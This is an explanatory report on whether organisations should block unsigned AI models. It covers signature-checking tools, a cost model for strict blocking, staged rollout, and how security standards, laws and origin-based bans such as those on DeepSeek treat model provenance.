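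An expiry date works best when a program enforces it. The insurer's signed approval already includes the date, so the loading program can refuse the model from 1 April. A renewal should require new tests, an updated risk estimate and another search for signed alternatives.

Automatic expiry can also cause harm. If the summariser stops without warning, letters will pile up and claimants will wait longer for their money. The insurer can reduce that risk by warning the owner two months ahead and keeping enough trained handlers to read the letters themselves. It might also allow a single 30-day extension, approved by someone more senior than the original approver.

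Some constraints never go away, since the uploader may never reply and the insurer's own version might turn out to be worse. PCI SSC allows for this by requiring a new evaluation every year instead of setting an end date. A long-running exception can be acceptable if it passes each evaluation on current evidence. But if the insurer keeps renewing the same kind of exception, its rule probably doesn't suit its work. It would do better with a rule that lets unsigned models run offline under fixed conditions and saves exceptions for unusual cases.

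## What happens when every unsigned model is blocked?

A company could avoid managing exceptions by granting none. It would run only models with a valid signature from an identity it had chosen to trust. At the insurer, this rule would block the pseudonymous uploader's model and any quantised copy of a model made by somebody the insurer hasn't approved. It would also block the hospital's handwriting model, even though a researcher confirmed its hash by phone.

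### How a block works

The company first lists the identities it trusts. Each entry names an account, such as an email address or an automated build process, and the login service that must have confirmed it. The company must also block models signed by identities not on the list, because anyone can open an account and sign a model.

The company can check models against the list at three points:

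- **At download**, an internal registry fetches models from public hubs and keeps only those that pass. This works only if the firewall stops staff from fetching models directly.
- **At deployment**, the system that starts programs on the company's servers checks the model before starting the program that will run it.
- **At load**, the program checks the files just before reading them into memory. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that signs a model's hash after fine-tuning and stops a later load if any part of the check fails.

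A company that blocks every unsigned model needs checks at more than one point, because an engineer who copies a model from a USB stick bypasses the download check, and files can change between deployment and loading. It also has to block any model whose check can't finish, so a fault in the checking program can stop legitimate work.

### The Validation Operator

Sigstore's Model Validation Operator is an add-on that checks models at deployment on Kubernetes. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the process:

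1. An administrator writes a record that gives the location of the model and its signature, the signer's exact identity and the login service.
2. An engineer puts a label on the pod that will use the model. A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes starts one or more programs together.
3. When Kubernetes creates the pod, the operator notices the label and inserts an extra program that has to finish before the others start.
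4. The extra program verifies the model. If the check succeeds, the main program starts. If it fails, the pod doesn't start.

The operator ignores pods without the label. If an engineer forgets the label, or leaves it off to meet a deadline, Kubernetes starts the model unchecked. Adding the label afterwards has no effect until somebody recreates the pod. Installing the operator blocks unsigned models only if the company also rejects every pod that lacks the label.

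By default, Sigstore's older admission tool similarly checks only the namespaces (separately managed sections of a cluster of servers) that opt in, according to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*. An administrator can instead have it check every namespace that hasn't opted out, as a strict rule requires.

The version of the operator that Sigstore describes also supports only one record per namespace. If each record names one signer, an insurer with models from five producers would need five namespaces or would have to sign all the models with its own key. Using its own key is simpler, but the block would then enforce the insurer's approval, not the producers' signatures.

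Sigstore calls this version an early proof of concept. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:4276* (2026) announced a preview release in March 2026 for OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* warns that preview features may be incomplete and doesn't recommend them for production, so an organization that relied on the operator would need to do its own thorough testing.

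### The promotion gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks more than a model's signature. A model must pass it before entering any trusted environment, whether for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

The gate requires two sets of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions and settings that produced the model. Release claims cover the model's file formats, any code in its folder, scan results and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. Each claim includes the model's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

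The gate checks the file formats, verifies any signatures, and scans the files and software packages for known dangers. It can also use reports from security tools that monitored the model as it ran, such as records of attempts to contact outside servers. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons.

The paper's gate differs from a simple block mainly because it can quarantine models. In one example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what the team could do, such as convert the files or obtain a signature. If the company loads the model in isolation and it behaves suspiciously, the gate blocks it. Tan and colleagues assume that trustworthy provenance will often be missing, so their gate needs an option other than refusal for unsigned models.

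The paper contains no test results. It describes a plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. The planned measurements include the delay for each model, the number of harmless models flagged, the frequency of exceptions and the share of quarantine records that include instructions for staff on fixing the problem.

The plan would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A gate that quarantined every model would score 100%, so telling a useful gate from an obstructive one would also require counting the harmless models it flags.

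### The time a check takes

Checking a signature means hashing the whole model, which can delay a service that starts many copies. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) tries to shorten the delay by hashing on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs the model.

An ordinary hash function processes a file in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at once. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, using the same tree structure as Sigstore's log.

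The layers of a model are usually scattered across the GPU's memory. Copying them into one continuous area before hashing took as much extra memory as the model, or 8,623 MB for the largest model tested. Sentry's "in-place" method instead keeps a table of each layer's location and hashes the layers where they are, which took 54 MB.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with hashing on an ordinary processor, using five models of 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The in-place method was usually the fastest, at 11 to 269 times the speed of the ordinary processor, with the largest gain for the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, the usual choice for signing models, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the main test machine, because modern processors have special instructions for that function. The ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash the largest model, and a 269-fold gain would cut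 that to about a tenth of a second.

Sentry can also check training data as it arrives. With small batches, checking on the ordinary processor took 41% of the data-processing time for a set of images and 76% for a set of texts, compared with 13% and 5% using Sentry.

The tests used models that are small by 2026 standards, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs. Sentry also hashes the weights after the program has loaded them, when a pickle file could already have run its code, so it can't replace the rule on file formats. Its hash doesn't cover the template or the configuration file either. But it checks the copy of the weights that will actually be used, so nobody can change them between a check on the stored files and the load.

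The insurer's overnight job doesn't need Sentry's speed, since it can easily wait a minute for an ordinary processor to hash the model.

### The case for allowing no exceptions

Supporters of a strict rule point out that it takes little work to apply. A program makes each decision in seconds, and nobody has to estimate risks, write justifications or review a register every quarter.

Critics answer that the cost moves to the teams whose models the program refuses. In the illustrative figures used earlier for thresholds, the insurer runs 200 models a year, 1 in 1,000 contains an attack, a compromise costs $5 million, and each model is worth $20,000 a year more than the next best option. If we assume, generously, that signed models never contain attacks, the block removes the whole expected loss.

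| Protection already in place | Most the block could save in a year | Useful models it can cost before it loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, and containment that works nine times in ten | $20,000 | 1 |
| Scanner, and containment that works half the time | $100,000 | 5 |
| Scanner only | $200,000 | 10 |
| None | $1 million | 50 |

A strict block therefore helps companies with few other protections most, such as a small firm with no security staff. A company with good containment gains little from the block on average, but may still want it where a single compromise could ruin the company.

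The next argument is that a rule without exceptions holds up under deadline pressure, because an automatic check still runs when people are in a hurry. People do skip checks to save time. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 14.7% of the users verified a base model by auditing it or inspecting its weights. Another 11.6% didn't check a model's ancestry at all, and the researchers describe them as trusting institutions so that they can keep up their speed.

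But teams may instead put pressure on whoever controls the list of trusted identities. If the claims team can't get an exception, it can ask an administrator to add the pseudonymous uploader's account to the list and ask the uploader to sign the model. Or an engineer could sign it with the company's own key. Either way, the model would pass, and the company would have made an exception without recording a reason, an owner or an expiry date. A strict rule will hold up under pressure only if adding a name to the list requires as much scrutiny as granting an exception would.

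Supporters also expect that refusing unsigned models will push producers to sign them. Users in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues rejected models that lacked information they needed, often switching to a better-documented one. The comparison of four software registries described earlier found that compulsory signing increased the number of signatures.

A registry has more power than a customer, though, because it can reject an upload, whereas a producer may never learn that the insurer refused its model. Producers are also short of time. In the same survey, 64% of those who answered said that deadlines always or often kept them from documenting a model fully, and 60% of producers expected resistance to a mandatory format for recording a model's components and origins. Signing takes much less work than that, so it might meet less resistance, but the survey didn't cover signing, and its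 response rates were only 5% to 7%. Pressure on producers is likely to be stronger if hubs or many large customers demand signatures, or if a law requires them.

### The case against

Few public models are signed. If the old estimate of under 2% still held, blocking every unsigned model would exclude nearly everything on Hugging Face. But a company may need only 20 of the two million models there, and large producers such as NVIDIA and Cohere have started signing theirs. The insurer can check whether a block is practical by listing the models it uses now and looking for a signed alternative to each. A team that needs a general chat model will probably find a signed one more easily than a team that needs a model to read handwritten Welsh.

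Critics also warn that staff will get around the rule. An engineer might run a blocked model on a laptop, or paste letters into a public chatbot. Under the insurer's usual controls, the scanner misses 20% of attacks and 10% of those get past containment, so 2% of malicious models succeed. On an unprotected laptop, all of them might succeed. In that case, the block would increase the number of compromises if staff secretly ran more than 2 of every 100 models that the insurer would otherwise have admitted. The damage might be smaller if the laptop held less data.

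Few good measurements exist of how often this happens. The flair developers switched off a restricted loader because it got in their way, and the survey Barracuda published found many informal workarounds. Ajibode and colleagues found that people resisted rules about models mainly because of the extra work and disruption, and seldom because they disagreed with the aim.

JFrog, which sells a system for storing and checking software, commissioned a survey of 1,508 security, development and operations staff in eight countries. Its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations run AI models themselves in some form. In a summary also published by JFrog (2026), India and Australia had the highest reported use of automated tools to detect unapproved AI, at 60% and 58%. Even there, about two in five organisations didn't report having such a tool,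 and they might not notice if a block led staff to run models on their laptops.

Supporters of strict rules reply that any control can provoke workarounds, and that the insurer should block the easy ones. It could stop laptops from reaching public hubs and chatbots. It could also offer quick model reviews, but if reviewers can approve an unsigned model, the policy is no longer zero tolerance.

The last objection is that people may mistake a signature for a safety check. Keras's "safe mode" reassured most respondents in Digregorio and colleagues' survey, and a badge reading "signed" or "verified" could have the same effect. The insurer can display "publisher identified" instead, and still apply its format rule, isolation and output checks to signed models.

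Company-wide assurances can be misleading too. JFrog reports that 97% of organisations claim certified governance of their models. It argues that the 495 malicious models it found on Hugging Face call this into question, but those models may never have entered any of these organisations. Other answers in the survey give better reason for doubt. While 59% reported being able to see the full origin of the software they run, 48% needed a week or more to produce proof for an audit. Answers also varied with seniority, even on the simple question of how many programming languages their organisation used. Among top executives, 64% said seven or more, compared with 35% of staff without management duties.

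### Evidence from signed software

Ordinary software has a much longer history of compulsory signing. Modern versions of Windows require a signature on drivers, the programs that control hardware and have very wide permissions. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, met this requirement with signing keys stolen from two hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. SolarWinds signed its attackers' code along with its own, so they didn't need to steal a key.

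Other attackers install a genuine signed driver with a known flaw, then exploit the flaw. Microsoft now publishes a blocklist of such drivers. The company could similarly keep a list of model hashes that it refuses regardless of who signed them, and update the list when somebody discovers a bad release.

Compulsory signing still helps, because most criminals couldn't obtain two companies' keys as Stuxnet's makers did. But these cases show that it mostly filters out less capable attackers, so a company shouldn't relax its other controls after adopting it.

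The lessons may not fully apply to models. When investigators find malicious code in a signed program, the certificate's issuer can revoke the certificate. A backdoor in a model's weights may never be found, so nobody would know to stop trusting the signer. A strict rule also affects models differently because people often fine-tune or quantise them, and each new version needs a new signature.

JFrog's customers each brought in a median of 509 new software packages in 2025, many of them automatically as parts of other packages. A company that chooses a few dozen models a year can have someone examine each one, so it has less need for an automatic rule for models than for packages.

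A company can't rely on its existing application allowlist, which lets a computer run only approved programs, to block unsigned models. The operating system treats a model as a file that Python opens, and Python is an approved program. Even a pickle file that runs an attacker's commands inside Python may not look like a new program. The company therefore needs to check signatures in the model registry or in the program that loads the model.

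### From logging to blocking

A company that blocks every unsigned model without preparation may stop models its staff depend on. It can identify those models beforehand by running the same check in three stages.

| Stage | What happens when a check fails | What to measure | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The model runs, and the program records the failure | Share of model loads that the check covers; causes of failure; models with no signed alternative | The check covers nearly every load, and staff can explain the failures |
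| Warning | The model runs, but its owner gets a deadline for fixing the problem | Share of warnings resolved; time taken; attempts to download models outside the registry | Every important model has a signature, a replacement or an agreed end date |
| Blocking | The model doesn't run | Harmless models refused; additions to the trusted list; models found on laptops; hours of work lost | The company keeps measuring, and reviews the rule if workarounds increase |

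Logs should distinguish a missing signature, a signature from somebody who isn't on the list, and a signature that doesn't match the files. A missing signature is normal for most public models. A mismatch means the files have changed, perhaps because an engineer edited a setting or an attacker altered them. The insurer should block mismatches from the first day, since whoever made a harmless change can explain it and have the new version approved.

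Models that the program never checks are easy to overlook. If the program logs 180 successful checks and the insurer has 200 models, the other 20 may be running in pods without the label. The insurer needs a separate inventory to find them, including any models that started before the check existed. Google Cloud's *Use the Sigstore signature check* describes a service that verifies signatures on packaged programs already running in a cluster, and a similar service for models would help.

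The stages can start at different times on different systems. The insurer could block unsigned models for agents with access to payments while only logging them on isolated research machines. Warnings need a firm end date, because staff who see the same one every day for a year will stop reading it.

Once the block is on, the insurer should test it every month with three harmless models: one with no signature, one with a file that an engineer changed after it was signed, and one in a pod without the label. If any of them starts, the insurer is still running models that its rule forbids.

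## What do standards and governments require?

Most standards and laws on AI security would let the insurer run the pseudonymous uploader's model offline if it could show that it had assessed the risk. They call for some check on a model's origin or integrity but let the company decide which models to refuse. One draft standard, however, requires companies to block unsigned models. Governments have also banned some models because of who made them, whether or not the models are signed.

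These texts differ in how binding they are. A company can ignore guidance without a penalty. A certification standard matters once a customer or contract requires the certificate. A law binds every organisation it covers, often starting years after its adoption.

### Guidance from eight countries

The Australian Cyber Security Centre updated its guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-signed it, and NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is a nearly identical edition. The agencies wrote it mainly for governments and large organisations, and let each organisation decide which measures to prioritise "based on their own risk assessment".

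The advice is firmest on file formats. The agencies recommend restricted loading settings and formats that can't execute code "where possible", because these rarely have significant downsides. This is consistent with the insurer's rule on pickle files.

The agencies recommend using trusted and reputable providers where possible, but warn that this doesn't remove all risk. They also advise treating everything from the web as untrusted. Read literally, that includes a signed model from NVIDIA's catalogue as well as a stranger's upload, so treating a model as untrusted can't mean forbidding it.

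Signatures get a weaker recommendation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists them with checksums and hashes as ways to check a model's integrity, and points out that these checks can't reveal changes made before publication. It doesn't say what to do when a model has no signature. Each organisation decides that for itself, along with what a model must pass to enter the registry of approved versions that the agencies recommend.

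The agencies also tell organisations to require an AI bill of materials, a list of the data, software and other components that went into a system. The pseudonymous uploader hasn't supplied one, and "insurance text" would be too vague an entry. The guidance doesn't cover a missing bill of materials either, so the insurer would have to record the gap and decide whether its other controls were enough.

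Two of the recommendations can conflict. To disrupt malicious code hidden among a model's weights, the agencies suggest pruning the model (removing some of its weights), compressing it or fine-tuning it. Each of these changes invalidates the producer's signature, as quantisation does, so the company has to check the signature first and then sign the altered model itself. It should also test the altered model, because the agencies warn that these techniques often reduce performance.

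Both a strict block on unsigned models and the insurer's exception for letter summaries would be consistent with this guidance, so the claims team and the security manager can't use it to settle an argument. It is more useful as a list of questions for whoever approves the model, such as how the organisation ensures that nobody has maliciously modified it. For the uploader's model, the insurer could answer that question only for the period since it first downloaded the model.

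### OWASP's rule on unsigned files

OWASP publishes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a list of 191 security requirements meant to be testable. Each has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, that need to withstand sophisticated attacks. The insurer's summariser reads medical details, so it should meet Level 2.

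*C03 モデルライフサイクル管理と変更管理 (Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control)*, a Japanese translation of a draft chapter, has the strictest rule among these standards. At Level 1, an authorised entity must cryptographically sign every model artifact, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any fine-tuned version. The company must verify the signatures when it approves a deployment and when it loads the model, and must block anything unsigned or altered, with no exceptions.

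The draft doesn't say that the "authorised entity" has to be the producer. The insurer could authorise its own security team to review and sign the uploader's model, which would then pass. On this reading, the rule stops staff from deploying files that nobody has approved but still lets the company approve a stranger's model.

Another requirement rules out that route at Level 3. The company must keep a record of each model's origin that includes test results, signature details, the environments in which the model may run and checksums of the training data. The insurer can't calculate checksums for data it has never seen, so the uploader's model would fail. A signed model from a famous developer would also fail if the developer kept its training data secret and didn't publish checksums.

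The draft treats failed tests more leniently than missing signatures. Level 1 calls for automated security tests with pass and fail thresholds, but only Level 3 requires a failure to block deployment automatically. Even at Level 3, a person named in advance can override the block by recording a business justification. A Level 1 company could therefore have an absolute rule about signatures but let staff decide what to do about a model that fails these tests. This is defensible only because a program can check a signature without error, whereas a test may fail for a harmless reason.

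The same chapter also covers hosted models, where the customer has no files to check. At Level 2, logs must record the exact model identifier that the provider returned, or record that it returned none. At Level 3, if the provider doesn't reveal enough about the model's identity or about changes to it, the system must refuse to run or somebody must explicitly approve its use. That approval is effectively a compensating control, though the chapter doesn't call it one, because it replaces evidence that the provider won't supply.

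OWASP has released version 1.0 of AISVS and locked its text, which may differ from the draft's. AISVS is voluntary, but OWASP suggests using it to evaluate suppliers, and a customer could write it into a contract. A contract that cites a requirement by number should include the version number, because requirement numbers can change between versions.

OWASP expects each organisation to choose an AISVS level based on its system's risk profile, and states that AISVS is not a risk management framework. The organisation therefore assesses risk first, and the level it chooses determines which fixed rules apply. The draft's ban on unsigned files is the exception, because it starts at Level 1 and applies whatever the assessment finds.

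### Checks without a refusal rule

HITRUST runs a certification scheme for information security that is common in American healthcare. Its draft manual for AI requires an organisation to check "the cryptographic hashes and/or digital signatures" on downloaded models before use, "as applicable". The requirement also covers software packages, datasets and tools such as agents and plugins.

The "and/or" means that a hash is enough. The insurer's engineer could meet the requirement for that model by checking that the downloaded file matches the hash on the hub's page. A match would show only that the download was complete. HITRUST says the requirement is meant to keep unsafe assets out of the AI system, and this check falls far short of that.

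HITRUST doesn't require organisations to reject unsigned models. The words "as applicable" could even allow a model with neither a hash nor a signature, though an assessor might disagree. Assessors look at the company's policy and procedures, whether staff follow them, and how the company measures the results and deals with problems. A company could therefore score well with a policy that accepts unsigned models, as long as staff carry out the checks it describes.

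The requirement applies in every HITRUST assessment that includes the AI security option. A company can rely fully on its AI provider's result if the provider is responsible for the checks. This helps a customer of a hosted service, but not an insurer that downloads model files from an unknown source.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes a broader approach. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with 13 objectives in the model security domain (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), released in June, explain what a company that uses AI should do about each objective.

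The auditing guidelines tell customers to verify providers' attestations and to "evaluate AI implementation against business risk tolerance". The application security guidelines tell them to check that a provider's controls meet their own tolerance. A customer should also read the provider's independent audit reports and look for gaps that matter to its own use. To follow these instructions, a customer needs to have already set a tolerance to compare the provider's controls with.

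They also assume a provider that can answer questions. The Cloud Security Alliance defines an AI customer as one that consumes AI services, platforms or applications. This definition fits a purchased service better than a folder of model weights. The uploader has no audit report for the insurer to read. The insurer could record this as a gap and explain how isolation and human review limit the harm, which would amount to the exception it has already written.

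NIST has been developing "control overlays" for AI since August 2025, when it published a concept paper. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. The paper proposed separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

NIST's catalogue already contains a control that is close to a ban. CM-14, on signed components, prevents the installation of software the organisation has selected unless the organisation has verified a signature from a certificate it recognises. None of NIST's three standard baselines includes CM-14, but the baseline for high-impact systems includes a related control on authenticating software before installation, which also covers only the components the organisation names. A federal agency could add model weights to either list, or leave them off and explain why.

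### Laws and when they apply

The main European and American measures on security for outside models either require security that suits the risk or direct an agency to write its own policy. None forbids a model just because it is unsigned.

| Law or policy | Who has to follow it | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Security appropriate to the risks, including protection against poisoned data and pre-trained components where appropriate | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
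| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Due diligence on third-party components | From 11 December 2027 |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026, sections 1512 and 1513 | The Defense Department and, through its contracts, its suppliers | A department-wide policy on AI security and a security framework for suppliers | Law since December 2025; contract terms depend on the department |
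| US budget office memorandum M-26-05 | Federal agencies | Checks on software and hardware based on each agency's risk assessment | Since January 2026 |

So neither of the two European duties will apply yet in December 2026. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. One part of the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since September 2026, and it requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting.

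The AI Act's wording leaves a lot to judgement. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour, but the article's list of measures against poisoning begins with "where appropriate". Article 9 requires the provider to judge that the residual risk is acceptable, but sets no numerical threshold. A signature or containment could be part of the evidence for that judgement.

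The insurer's summariser would probably fall outside these rules even if the company operated in Europe. For insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not summarising letters. If the insurer built a health insurance pricing tool on the uploader's model and put it into service under its own name, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to explain how it had protected the system against a poisoned model from an uploader it couldn't identify.

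The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell products, so it wouldn't cover an insurer that used the model only on its own servers. If the insurer packaged the summariser as software and sold it to other insurers in the EU, it would become a manufacturer, and the downloaded model would presumably count as a third-party component.

Manufacturers must then make sure that outside components, including free and open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security. The Act's introductory text suggests, for example, checking whether a component receives regular security updates, looking it up in a database of known flaws, and running additional tests. Riskier components should get more scrutiny. These checks suit ordinary software better than model weights, because a flaw database can't list a backdoor that nobody has found.

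The American defence act deals with threats to models more directly. Section 1512 gave the Defense Department 180 days, until June 2026, to develop a policy on threats including tampering, data leaks, and attacks through model files or the supply chain. Section 1513 calls for a security framework that the department can build into its contracts. Congress left the choice of controls to the department, so a supplier has to check the department's policy and its own contract to find out whether it may use an unsigned model.

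Civilian policy has moved away from uniform rules. In 2022, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to have software producers attest, on a standard form, that they followed secure development practices. The office withdrew that policy in January 2026 and made the form optional. It argued that the old process had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must now keep an inventory of their software and hardware and choose checks that suit their own risks.

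The arguments about the standard form resemble those about blocking every unsigned model. A uniform rule is easy to apply, but an agency may treat a completed form as a reason to stop investigating. The new policy avoids that problem but requires more work from agencies with few security staff. Neither policy would have settled a case like the insurer's, because even the old one exempted open-source software that an agency obtained directly and for free.

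### Bans based on origin

Governments have been much less flexible about who makes a model than about whether it is signed. In February 2025, Australia ordered its federal departments to remove the products, applications and web services of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from government systems and devices. Australia's cyber security agency, by contrast, lets organisations decide how much weight to give a missing signature.

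This is zero tolerance based on origin. The approver decides by the developer's name alone, without considering how likely an attack is or which controls would contain it. The joint guidance instead lists a supplier's ownership as one consideration in a risk assessment, since an owner can influence a model's performance or bias and ownership can change over time.

The American defence act for 2026 also contains such a ban. It requires the Defense Department to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or DeepSeek's backer, the investment firm High-Flyer. The department can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research and testing, so even this ban isn't strictly zero tolerance. But a waiver requires a specific purpose, and good compensating controls alone aren't enough to obtain one.

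The case for such bans is strongest for DeepSeek's own app and web service, because Chinese law may require the company to give the authorities access to users' prompts. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted on this kind of concern by ordering the companies behind the app to stop processing Italian users' data. This concern doesn't apply to downloaded weights run on an offline machine.

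Downloaded weights may still contain a backdoor, and no test can rule one out. A government that thinks a rival state might order a developer to plant one therefore has some reason to refuse that developer's models everywhere. The government may also have intelligence that a private company lacks. Critics can answer that no test can rule out backdoors in models from approved countries either.

A company that isn't subject to a ban can use origin as one input to its estimate. The insurer could assume that a larger share of models contain attacks if a hostile government might control their developer. But nobody has counts of backdoors by country, so the figure would depend on a view about that government's intentions. Someone senior should make that judgement openly, rather than leave an engineer to choose a number.

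If DeepSeek signed a model, a valid signature would be excellent evidence of its origin, and under these bans a government department would have to refuse the model for that reason. The admission policy therefore has to check the signer against a list of banned developers as well as a list of trusted ones, because a program that checked only whether the signature was valid would let the model through.

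A list of banned signers catches only models that carry a banned developer's signature. Anyone can copy a banned model's weights, rename them and upload them unsigned or under their own signature. To enforce the ban against such copies, an organisation needs evidence of where each model came from. That need is a better reason to refuse unsigned models than a belief that signed ones are safe.

Derived models are harder to classify. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several models made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on the output of its own R1 model. The American company Perplexity then published a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. A ban on DeepSeek's "products" might cover the Llama and Qwen models but not Perplexity's, even though Perplexity's contains far more of R1's original weights.

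Whoever writes such a ban therefore has to state which derived models it covers, if any. If it covers only models that the banned developer released, staff can usually check the publisher's name. If it also covers fine-tuned copies, staff need a record of the model's lineage, or they can compare its weights with those of the banned model, which a fine-tuned copy will closely resemble. If it also covers models trained on the banned model's output, comparing weights won't help, and staff will have to rely on the producer's account of the training data.
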